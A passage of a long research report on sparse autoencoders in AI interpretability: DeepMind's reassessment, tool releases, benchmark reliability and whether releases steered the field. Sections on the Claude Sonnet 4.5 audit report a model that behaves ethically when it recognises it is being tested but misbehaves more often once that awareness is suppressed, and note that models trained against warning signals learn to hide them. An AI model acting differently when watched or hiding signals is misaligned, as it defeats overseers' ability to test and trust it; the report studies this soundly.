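Marks disagreed with part of the team's reasoning. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than a dense one. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, and its failure counted against interpretability in general at least as much as against SAEs. He would have preferred a test in which a person decides which latents the classifier may use.

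Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a similar method, using a language model instead of a person. The model ranked eight latents by how relevant they seemed to the task, and the researchers dropped the least relevant. On two of three datasets, this raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. Marks's objection also doesn't apply to DeepMind's test on whole reconstructions, which set no limit on the number of latents. The probe still did worse, so the SAEs had lost some of the information it needed.

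Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one behind the labels. If so, the latent would do worse on the labelled data but might better predict what the model does. A fairer test would use the latents to predict whether the model is about to refuse a request, which Smith and colleagues didn't try. They had already replied to such arguments in the post, saying that people need to detect harmful intent in practice and that a tool that doesn't isolate it is less useful, whatever the reason.

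Tom McGrath objected more broadly that a test that starts from a known concept doesn't measure what he valued in methods like SAEs, which is that they learn without labels and can therefore reveal something new. Nanda agreed that finding the unexpected remained promising, but said the experiment was meant to test researchers' more ambitious early hope that SAEs would also represent concepts crisply and completely.

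In the same exchange with Marks, Nanda said the harmful-intent experiment alone had not led him to make "such a drastic update". He also cited failures on several practical tasks and many other faults in SAEs, such as missing concepts and latents that failed to fire when they should. The few successes, he said, seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. His team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had come a close second to linear probes, but the size of the gap suggested to him that SAEs hadn't found the right concepts.

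Marks accepted many of these reasons but thought some of them should lower expectations of interpretability as a whole. If a simple classifier can do a job without anyone understanding the model, there is less need for interpretability of any kind. Conmy said he had become less optimistic about the whole field, but he still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort put into them.

### The look back in December 2025

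Nine months later, Google DeepMind judged its work on SAEs more harshly in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, saying that it had made "significant tactical errors" during 2024. It thought it would have progressed much faster if it had measured success on practical tasks instead of by reconstruction and sparsity. It had hoped that SAEs would make any activation readable, but it had learned little about whether this was possible in the six months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*.

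During that time, researchers had shown that SAEs still worked on very large models, and had found designs with lower error. But the team didn't know how low the error had to be for SAEs to be useful for a given purpose, and zero error seemed unrealistic. It learned far more from the probing and unlearning tests, even though most of the results were disappointing. It now saw SAEs as a powerful way to discover things without labels, but it recommended that researchers who can already state their question collect suitable examples and study those.

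Its main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a steering vector for the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted the vector, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. SAEs did no better than this simple method. DeepMind's team admitted that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to make such steering easier.

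The team also mentioned some evidence in SAEs' favor. In one study, they seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information in text, although they did worse when the data was only in English. The team also conceded that more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models might still succeed with enough time and investment.

The team could have run some of these tests much earlier. The harmful-intent experiment needed SAEs at only one layer of one model, and linear probes take very little compute to train, so a similar comparison before July 2024 would have used little compute next to the hundreds of SAEs in Gemma Scope. It might not have stopped the release, since one bad result in March 2025 wasn't enough to change the team's mind. But users of Gemma Scope would have had a comparison with a simpler method from the start, alongside the scores for sparsity and reconstruction.

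## What labs and outside researchers did after March 2025

Google DeepMind's team set aside fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025, but it and others kept using them. Two months later, Anthropic released tools built on transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. In December, DeepMind published a much larger set of SAEs than its first. Less than three weeks earlier, it had urged interpretability researchers to start from practical tasks and try simple methods first.

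### Anthropic's circuit tracer

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library for drawing attribution graphs, which show some of the steps a model took to reach a particular output. The points in such a graph are mostly transcoder latents that were active on one prompt, and the lines between them show how much each latent contributed to later ones. To calculate a line, researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed. Leaving aside the model's rescaling of activations between layers, the direct contribution of latent i to a later latent j at the same word is then:

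contribution = fᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the strength of latent i, dᵢ is its direction in the decoder, and eⱼ holds the encoder weights of latent j. If fᵢ is 2 and the product in brackets is 0.3, latent i adds 0.6 to the reading of latent j.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph might show latents for Dallas feeding a latent for Texas, which feeds the answer "Austin". The user can turn down the Texas latent and see whether the answer changes.

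Two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library with mentoring from Anthropic staff. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built a website where people can make graphs without programming. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, called this Neuronpedia's first collaboration with Anthropic.

The demonstrations used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, small open models from Google and Meta. For Gemma, the fellows used the transcoders in DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Anthropic's tool therefore worked on Gemma partly because DeepMind had already trained them. Anthropic also published unanalysed graphs and invited outsiders to look for interesting circuits in them, much as it had offered attribution dictionary learning to anyone with time to try it.

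### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base and chat versions.

| Component | Coverage |
|---|---|
| SAEs | Three places in every layer, in two sizes and at two sparsity levels |
| Transcoders | Every layer, with and without an added linear path from input to output |
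| Wider choice of sizes | Four layers of each model, with up to about 1 million latents |
| Crosscoders, which read and reconstruct several layers together | The same four layers |
| Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to many layers | The 270M and 1B models only |

The five models have 188 layers in total. With three places, two sizes, two sparsity levels and two versions of each model, the first row alone accounts for 4,512 SAEs. The original Gemma Scope had a little over 2,000, counted the same way.

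Cross-layer transcoders came from Anthropic's research on tracing circuits, which McDougall and colleagues credit in their technical paper. Only the two smallest models have them, because the number of decoder weights grows quickly with model size. A latent in one layer can write to that layer and every later one, so a model with n layers needs n(n + 1)/2 blocks of decoder weights, whereas ordinary transcoders need one block per layer. The 1B model has 26 layers and needs 351 blocks, while the 27B model, with 62 layers, would need 1,953 larger blocks.

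Several design choices fix faults that DeepMind's own tests had found. The first release's chat SAEs had not been trained on real conversations. For the new chat SAEs, the team took user prompts from public collections, had Gemma 3 answer them, and fine-tuned the base models' SAEs on the resulting conversations. The team also penalised latents that fire very often, a change it had tried in March, and used a form of Matryoshka training.

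The team changed how it controls sparsity too. Instead of charging λ for every active latent, it set a target L and added a penalty on the distance from that target:

penalty = λ (2/L) (number of active latents − L)²

With a target of 100 active latents, an SAE that uses 110 gets a penalty of 2λ, and one that uses 200 gets a penalty of 200λ. People who download the SAEs can therefore choose between sets with roughly known numbers of active latents.

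### Releasing tools for a method the team had set aside

In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post for other researchers dated 22 December, the team acknowledged that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, but said it still hoped the release would be useful to the community. The two positions are compatible because a release needs existing designs and people who want to use them, but doesn't require fundamental research, which means inventing better designs and finding out what SAEs can and can't do.

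The technical paper presents the release as a response to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models behave. The official announcement, also from McDougall and colleagues, cites research on hallucinations, information that models withhold and safer training, all of which used the first Gemma Scope. The team could expect another SAE design to add little to its own work and still think that SAEs would help hundreds of outsiders explore Gemma 3. It had also found SAEs most useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, which is easier when many people search.

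The team could reuse much of its earlier engineering, including the way it divided training among machines, but McDougall and colleagues describe the engineering as harder than before. DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for this release, roughly five times as much as for the first, and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. The technical paper is dated 16 September 2025, so most of the work probably took place in the six months after the team had called the field over-invested. The dates don't show when the project started, though, and a team that has promised or half finished a release has reasons to complete it.

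Google also benefited, because researchers who adopt Gemma Scope 2 study Google's own models. In the announcement, Google described it as, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. The company said it hoped researchers would use the tools to develop practical defences against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. This outlook was more hopeful than the one the team had given on 1 December.

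The release will also reach newcomers through ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the course's teaching material will switch from the 2024 SAEs to the new ones. Students will learn with DeepMind's SAEs whatever the team now thinks about SAE research.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

DeepMind's post of 1 December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, opens with Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it noticed it was being tested. The result was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave when it thought nobody was checking.

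When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted its two-prompt steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind notes that the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness, so the figure does not cleanly measure how the model acts without it.

The figure could also be too high. A vector made from two prompts may represent more than awareness of being tested. If it also represents something related to good behaviour, subtracting it could itself cause the misbehaviour that the test records. DeepMind's team doubted that this had happened but called it an important possibility to rule out. One check is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same length and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

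Even with that uncertainty, the 0% result was clearly misleading, and Anthropic could find that out by looking inside the model. Nobody had to understand Sonnet in detail, and SAEs did not beat the simple vector. But this is one case, and DeepMind chose it because it illustrated the argument unusually well.

### DeepMind's call to other researchers

DeepMind's team had influenced other researchers with Gemma Scope in 2024, and now it tried to do so by argument. In the post, the team urged researchers in industry and academia to take what it called a pragmatic approach. Researchers following this approach first choose a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They then find a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models that would show progress towards the goal. They start with prompting, reading the model's written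 reasoning, steering vectors and probes, and develop something more complicated only if these fail.

A proxy task can be a prediction. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing it should make the model comply, which anyone can check. The post also allows curiosity-driven research, but suggests setting a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and then testing any discovery on a task.

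People at DeepMind had already proposed another new direction in June 2025. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda also co-wrote, argued for conversations in which a model works out what its user understands and helps that person understand the model. In August, Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire invited academic and industry researchers to a meeting on the next five years of interpretability. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, prepared for that meeting, that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal, even though successes were increasing fast.

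In the post, Google DeepMind responds to the suspicion that its advice serves Google. It says the team has a lot of freedom to pursue what it thinks best in the long run and doesn't need to prove its usefulness to the company. Readers can't verify this, and Google managers would presumably welcome research that finds faults in products. The team's stronger argument is that people with no stake in Google's products had already reached much the same view. Stephen Casper, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt had argued for similar priorities from outside the big labs, and Casper's complaints about Anthropic in 2024 were largely about missing practical comparisons.

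The team acknowledges that it has frontier models, their training data and a lot of computing power, and says it chooses its own projects accordingly. It tried to leave these advantages out of its general advice, which it considers broadly applicable. Simple methods need less computing power and engineering, so in this respect the advice suits a student better than a lab. For example, a student can compute a steering vector from two prompts without any SAEs.

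But outsiders could not repeat the opening example, because only Anthropic could edit Sonnet's activations. They would have to study an open model that shows similar behaviour, or train one to show it. The post also says that projects on tiny models such as GPT-2 small need stronger justification, because the models' quirks may not carry over to modern systems. Those are the models that people with little money can study most thoroughly.

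Lindsey's group produced the best example in the post but doesn't fully follow the method the post recommends. DeepMind's team reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful along the way, and that he worries about focusing on them too much. His group tends to explore a puzzling behaviour with every tool it has until it understands what is going on. DeepMind's team thinks the group's skill and record justify more freedom than most readers should allow themselves.

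The call also showed that the team was unsure about the field as a whole. When asked whether too many people were attempting ambitious reverse-engineering, meaning a near-complete account of how a network works, the team said this was "pretty hard to tell". It had the impression that most researchers preferred curiosity-driven basic science, and it wanted some of them to change course but did not want the rest to stop.

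### The case for full understanding

One commenter on the post objected that important discoveries mostly come from open-ended curiosity. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, especially before developing them, and might have achieved less if they had considered only plans that would prove useful within ten years. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements. The team had anticipated the first commenter's objection and thought it might be right. Its members disagreed about how much basic science to do, but they expected researchers to do plenty of it anyway because they enjoy it.

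Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's 2024 work on SAEs, answered on 5 December with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself, not OpenAI's team. He compares simple experiments on a model to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. He expects full understanding of a network to help the way a proper debugger does, by showing at once which assumptions were wrong. He also thinks future AI will differ greatly from today's, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

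Gao disputes the claim that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Researchers can replace part of a model's activations with what their explanation predicts and measure how much worse the model becomes. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of this test, so researchers use weaker ones. He admits that this creates a bad incentive, because researchers who adopt a stricter test will get results that look no more impressive than earlier ones. He wants the field to reward the stricter work instead of abandoning the goal.

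Gao's evidence for progress comes from models that OpenAI trained from scratch with most of their connections removed. A well-known 2022 study explained how a small model picks the right name to complete a sentence, but the explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. In OpenAI's sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is difficult because his team built new, more readable models, while the earlier study explained an existing one.

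Gao defends the goal of complete understanding, but SAEs play only a small part in his plan. DeepMind's team also thought SAEs left too much unexplained to count as reverse-engineering. He and the team disagree about whether complete understanding is worth pursuing, but neither expects ordinary SAEs to provide it.

One reader doubted that "full understanding" could mean anything achievable, because a model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. This reader saw little difference between the pragmatic approach and the narrower goal of answering particular questions more reliably. Another defended ambitious work, arguing that training a model against a warning signal teaches it to hide the signal, while deeper understanding might let the developer correct the cause. A third was pleased that OpenAI and DeepMind were trying different approaches and hoped they would keep publishing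 both.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, posted on 18 December, takes a third position. It proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One part compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers questions using only that list. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they undo superposition. Defenders of SAEs could adopt this argument, and then wouldn't need to show that latents match the model's true concepts. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, notes that people can't interpret and act on every SAE latent, and considers methods that let them question and edit models in ordinary language.

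### Known features and random directions

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. As in real models, some features were common and many were very rare. They gave the SAEs the right number of latents and the right sparsity. All four SAE designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered very different shares of the features.

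| Design | Every feature equally common | Some common, many rare |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The 9% figure at the start of this report is therefore the upper end for three designs, and TopK did several times better. The three weaker designs include JumpReLU, which DeepMind used in both Gemma Scope releases. TopK succeeded in the easier setting, so the data there contained enough information to find the features, and the other designs failed there because of how they learn. When some features were rare, all four designs found mainly the common ones. This is worrying for safety research, where the concept that matters may seldom appear. But nobody knows whether real models store concepts as thousands of random directions, so the percentages may not apply to them.

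The second half of the study used real models. The researchers trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values, so that they could learn much less, and compared them with ordinary SAEs. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing what the model has learned about something.

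These SAEs were only partly random. In one version, each latent's direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any concept at right angles to the starting point, which leaves considerable room to learn. In another version, the directions were fixed, but the encoder could still learn when to use them. The results show that a good score on the usual tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's own concepts, but they don't show that SAEs learn nothing.

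### Can the benchmarks tell SAEs apart?

David Chanin, who helps maintain the SAE Lens library, checked the tests themselves in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He ran SAEBench five times on a single SAE from Gemma Scope, changing only the random seed. One test measures whether switching off chosen latents damages recognition of one category but not others. With 50 latents, its average score was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by at least 0.083 for a single run of each to rank them reliably. With 500 latents, scores on this test and a related one fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using either test to judge SAEs.

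He also trained four slightly different versions of one design, each from three random starts. On many of the tests, a different version scored best for each start. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other three came from Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 probing datasets.

Chanin wants better benchmarks so that people can build better SAEs. But his results cast doubt on some of the progress reported since 2024, because researchers may have spent some of their effort refining chance results.

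*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) shows how small the differences can be. In one comparison, ten times as much training data raised the probing score for single latents from 0.719 to 0.730. That gain of 0.011 is below the 0.035 that Chanin estimated as the smallest reliable difference on that test, although he measured it on a different SAE.

Results like these also make large releases look less necessary for some purposes. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* describes SAEs trained on only 50 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One group of these SAEs averaged 0.765 accuracy when classifying text using a single latent. Chanin reported 0.763 for a Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer, which was trained on at least 80 times as much text. The two studies prepared their data differently, so the match is only suggestive,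 and probing scores can't show whether the smaller training run missed rare concepts. Still, a researcher studying one layer may lose little by training their own SAE instead of using a released one.

### What labs released in 2026

The strongest case for SAEs in a 2026 lab release came from Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides 544 SAEs, covering every layer of seven Qwen models. Each SAE has between about 32,000 and 128,000 latents and uses the TopK rule to keep 50 or 100 of them active.

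Alibaba's team complains that researchers mostly use SAEs to describe a model after training, and sets out to show that SAEs can also help build one. In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a strongly active latent for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got an answer in English. It then added a penalty during training for such latents firing in the wrong place. To address endless repetition, the team amplified the latents responsible and so generated bad examples that the model could learn to avoid.

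The team also uses latents to find redundant questions in tests. One of its examples pairs a question about the percentage of spools of thread that are blue with a question about the percentage of socks that are red. Both require the same skill. If many questions in a test activate the same latents, a shorter test would save computing time and might rank models equally well.

These uses give a lab a direct commercial reason to train SAEs, one that DeepMind and Anthropic had hardly mentioned. But the evidence comes from the team that made the SAEs, and the team chose successes like the Chinese latent as examples. An independent comparison on Qwen models, like the one Wu and colleagues made on Gemma, would be more convincing. The *Qwen-Scope* team also hopes to encourage outside research on its own family of models, much as DeepMind did with Gemma Scope.

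Other labs released work using other methods. In early 2026 Anthropic released a paper and code on the "Assistant Axis", a direction related to how closely a model keeps to its usual character as an assistant, and Neuronpedia hosted a demo. By June, Neuronpedia also offered OpenAI's sparse models, the kind Gao based his case on. Neither release depends on a large dictionary of latents. Neuronpedia doesn't host everything that labs publish, so there may be other releases, but these suggest that the labs had no shared favourite method.

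Outside researchers made SAEs for models that the labs' own releases didn't cover. The June list includes sets by Chanin for Google's Gemma 4 and for Olmo 3, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. It also includes a set by Andy Arditi for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. In August 2026, Google still offered the original SAEs from Lieberum and colleagues for Gemma 2 in its documentation.

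## Whether the releases caused the concentration

In his summary of the 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin calls sparse autoencoders (SAEs) the biggest bet of mechanistic interpretability. The labs' free tools are only one possible reason so much research went into SAEs. The labs' papers, and the publicity for them, may have drawn researchers to the method. Lab staff mentored many newcomers, who may have followed their mentors' interests. The method may also have looked promising to anyone who understood superposition, and students had the resources to try it on a small model.

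### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When SAE work should grow | Which models people should study | Who should take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tools | After the releases of 2024 | Those with released SAEs | People with little computing power, even if they know nobody at a lab |
| Lab papers and publicity | After October 2023 and May 2024 | Any open model | Readers everywhere, including people from other fields |
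| Mentoring by lab staff | With each new group of trainees | Whatever the mentors work with | Trainees, and later their colleagues |
| A promising method | Once researchers understood superposition, with a decline after bad results | Any model, including closed ones | Labs and outsiders alike |
| Low cost | As soon as people knew the method | Very small ones | Students and independent researchers more than labs |

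Several explanations can be true of the same project. Suppose a student reads about Claude's Golden Gate Bridge latent, wants to find something similar, and manages it only because Gemma Scope exists. The project needed both the paper and the tool, so we can't assign each a percentage of the credit. We can still ask how many such projects would not have happened if the labs had published their papers but kept their SAEs private.

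### Work that came before the tools

The earliest SAE research on language models can't have depended on released SAEs. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published the post "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders" in 2022, according to the references in *Sparse Transformer* (2026). That was more than a year before Bloom shared his SAEs for GPT-2, and the paper by Cunningham's group also came before them. So free tools did not start the concentration, though they may have become important later.

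A lab's ideas may have drawn researchers to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition in tiny networks gave them a reason to want such a method, though the method itself was much older. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces SAEs to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, including a 1996 study by Olshausen and Field. Once researchers thought in terms of superposition, anyone who knew that literature had a technique ready to try. Cunningham's group and Anthropic published their versions within weeks of each other, as one would expect if well-informed people in different places found the method promising.

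By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had all used a lot of computing power on SAEs. None of them needed free tools, a mentor from another lab or a method that required little computation, so they must have been responding to the promise of SAEs, to each other's papers or to both. Many outsiders probably took up SAEs for the same reasons.

### Counts of papers

Nobody seems to have published a quarterly count of SAE papers from 2023 to 2026, or measured their share of interpretability research. The closest substitute is *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. It found "mechanistic interpretability" in 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The count grew by a factor of 3.7 from 2024 to 2025, but the conferences also grew, from 14,399 papers to 19,800,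 so the topic's share of all papers grew by a factor of 2.7, from about 0.19% to 0.51%.

The jump comes at the right time for Gemma Scope to have caused it. Papers for the 2024 conferences were due by about May 2024, and papers for the 2025 conferences between roughly October 2024 and May 2025. DeepMind released Gemma Scope between those two rounds of deadlines. But OpenAI published its SAE paper in the same gap, and Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet came out the same week as the last deadline for the 2024 conferences, so yearly totals can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the publicity around the papers.

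The growth may also have had little to do with SAEs. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of papers on reasoning grew 4.6-fold, and the number on world models, which predict how an environment will change, grew fourfold. Thirty of the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022 at least tripled at some point in the next three years. Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the rise of mechanistic interpretability to the spread of large language models, because people want to understand systems they use in medicine or law. That desire would increase interest in every kind of interpretability, even without SAEs.

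*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60% combined. If effort became too concentrated, this happened within interpretability rather than across AI safety research as a whole. Wiblin's summary says that mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research. That could be true of newcomers choosing a topic even while the topic's share of published papers is falling.

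*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), is the largest collection of SAE studies. It reviews 138, of which one dates from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these counts as steady growth. They searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards, and they date each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts towards 2025. For example, they date the paper by Cunningham's group to 2024, although it appeared in September 2023. A similar delay could move a paper from before Gemma Scope's release to after it.

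### When opinion turned

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga recalls that interpretability researchers were very excited about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023 and especially in 2024. Later, people told him that SAEs don't work and implied that he should find another topic. He considers this an overcorrection.

Gemma Scope was still free during this change of mood, and it worked as well as before. If people had used SAEs mainly because someone had already trained them, the bad news should have made little difference. If they had used SAEs because the method looked promising, or because labs they respected were enthusiastic, they should have started to abandon them. The anecdote therefore suggests that promise and publicity drew people to SAEs more than free tools did, but it is one person's impression.

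Lamsiyah and colleagues' figures suggest that people left only some kinds of SAE research. SAE design was the subject of 12 of the 53 studies from 2025 and 10 of the 66 from 2026. Studies of safety and alignment rose from six to nine, as did studies of circuits and reasoning. Outsiders may have lost interest in building better SAEs while continuing to use the ones they could download. If so, free tools mattered more to people who wanted to apply the method than to those who wanted to improve it, who were drawn mostly by its promise. But the numbers are small, and the problem with publication dates affects them too.

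### Which models people studied

A shift in SAE studies towards Gemma 2 after July 2024 would be only limited evidence that free tools direct research. Google published the weights of Gemma 2 9B in late June 2024, but it released those of Gemma 2 2B on 31 July, the same day as the Gemma Scope SAEs. There is therefore no earlier period in which outsiders could study the 2B model without the SAEs. Researchers also tend to move to new open models, and some would have chosen Gemma 2 even without Gemma Scope.

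How researchers worked is better evidence. In at least 64 (46%) of the 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed, researchers used or compared existing SAEs, and building new ones was not the main contribution. Some of these teams could have trained their own SAEs for a small model, but others probably couldn't have, or wouldn't have thought it worth the effort.

GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B recur in the survey's detailed comparisons, and researchers can download SAEs for all three. Llama is the most informative case because Meta made the model, while other groups made the SAEs. One team that studied differences between Chinese and English grammar, for example, used a set called OpenSAE. Researchers apparently choose models that have SAEs available, whether or not a frontier lab trained the SAEs.

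The availability of SAEs can also affect results. The benchmark CLaS-Bench tests ways of making Llama answer in a chosen language. Its makers could compute ordinary steering vectors at any layer, but they could test SAEs only at layers for which someone had released them. The best steering vector, at layer 20, scored 84.5, and the best SAE direction, at layer 25, scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that because the available layers differed, the whole gap can't be attributed to SAEs.

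Researchers have also used SAEs where the released tools are of little use. Lamsiyah and colleagues list 12 studies of speech or of models that combine text with images or sound, 11 of them from 2026. Someone studying a speech recognition system can't use SAEs for Gemma 2 and most likely has to train new ones. The free tools seem to have had a clear influence on which text models and layers people studied, but they explain less about why people wanted to use SAEs.

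### Mentors, co-authors and citations

Lab staff were closely involved in much of the best-known outside work on SAEs. The references in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) list Nanda last, the usual place for a senior researcher, on two such papers, the one that introduced SAEBench and one whose title states that SAEs "do not find canonical units of analysis". Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges also worked on both. DeepMind staff also mentored or advised the people behind Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, the study of 113 probing datasets and the paper on unlearning.

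A few mentors can therefore account for many prominent papers, but not easily for the whole field. Those papers are prominent partly because their co-authors are well known, and nobody seems to have counted how many SAE papers have no connection to a lab.

A broader study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), examined papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities, and found surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups. This may understate how much labs worked with outsiders, because much of the mentoring in SAE research took place in training programmes, and a student there who belonged to none of the six universities would not have counted as an academic co-author.

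Strauss and colleagues also measured how often other researchers cite the companies, and the results show that outsiders read what the labs publish. Company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for papers from the universities. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

Citations can't show that the papers changed what their readers worked on. A student who chose SAEs because they could train one on a laptop, or because a mentor suggested the topic, would still cite Anthropic. The companies' lead in safety research is also weak evidence of their influence in interpretability, because it came mainly from papers on training models to behave well and on testing them.

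### A comparison that could settle it

Someone could study the effect of releases the way Murray and colleagues studied lab mice, by comparing models that received a set of SAEs with similar models that didn't, before and after the release. Gemma 3 is a better subject than Gemma 2 because Google published most of the Gemma 3 models in March 2025 and their SAEs in December, so outsiders had the models for nine months without the full set of tools. The comparison model should be an open model of similar size and age, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen models before the company released its own SAEs in 2026.

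Let G be the percentage of interpretability papers that study Gemma 3, and C the percentage that study the comparison model. Then:

effect = (G_after − G_before) − (C_after − C_before)

Suppose G rises from 10% to 25% and C from 12% to 15%. The estimated effect is 15 − 3 = 12 percentage points. With 100 papers before the release and 100 after it, each on a single model, the standard error would be about 8 points, so the difference could easily be chance. With 400 papers in each period, the standard error would fall to about 4 points. Khanbayov and Kurban found only 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, so to reach 400 per period a researcher would have to include preprints and perhaps forum posts.

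Gemma 3 might also become more popular for reasons unrelated to SAEs, such as better software for running it. To account for this, the researcher could repeat the calculation for papers that have nothing to do with interpretability and subtract any effect that appears there too. The researcher would also need to look at the months before December 2025. Outside demand helped prompt Gemma Scope 2, so interest in Gemma 3 may already have been rising.

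A positive result would show that the release changed which model people studied, but not that it concentrated the field on SAEs. If 20 more SAE papers on Gemma 3 appeared and 20 fewer on other models, the release would only have moved SAE work to Gemma 3. If the total number of SAE papers rose while the number using other interpretability methods fell, the release would have drawn effort away from those methods. The researcher would therefore have to record both the model and the method for every paper, including papers that don't use SAEs.

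Lamsiyah and colleagues' published register of 138 studies, which has fields for the model and the SAEs used, would be a good starting point, but it is incomplete and doesn't cover the rest of interpretability. Even a complete register wouldn't be enough to fully measure what happened in 2024. By December 2025 most people in the field had heard of SAEs and formed an opinion, so a release then may have changed fewer minds than the first Gemma Scope did.

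### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Another line of research shows what can happen when a lab offers publicity, code and money but no trained components. In December 2023, two months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, OpenAI's Superalignment team published a paper on how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Since no such systems existed, the team used a weak model in place of the human. It trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a task, had it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. The question was how far the stronger model could surpass its teacher. The team measured this as:

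performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. With an improved training method, GPT-4 typically performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than its teacher.

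OpenAI released code so that others could run similar experiments on open models. With Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, it also announced a $10 million grant programme for outside research on supervising very capable AI. The topic therefore started with at least as much publicity and money as SAEs did, and it suited students about as well because small versions of the experiment cost little to run.

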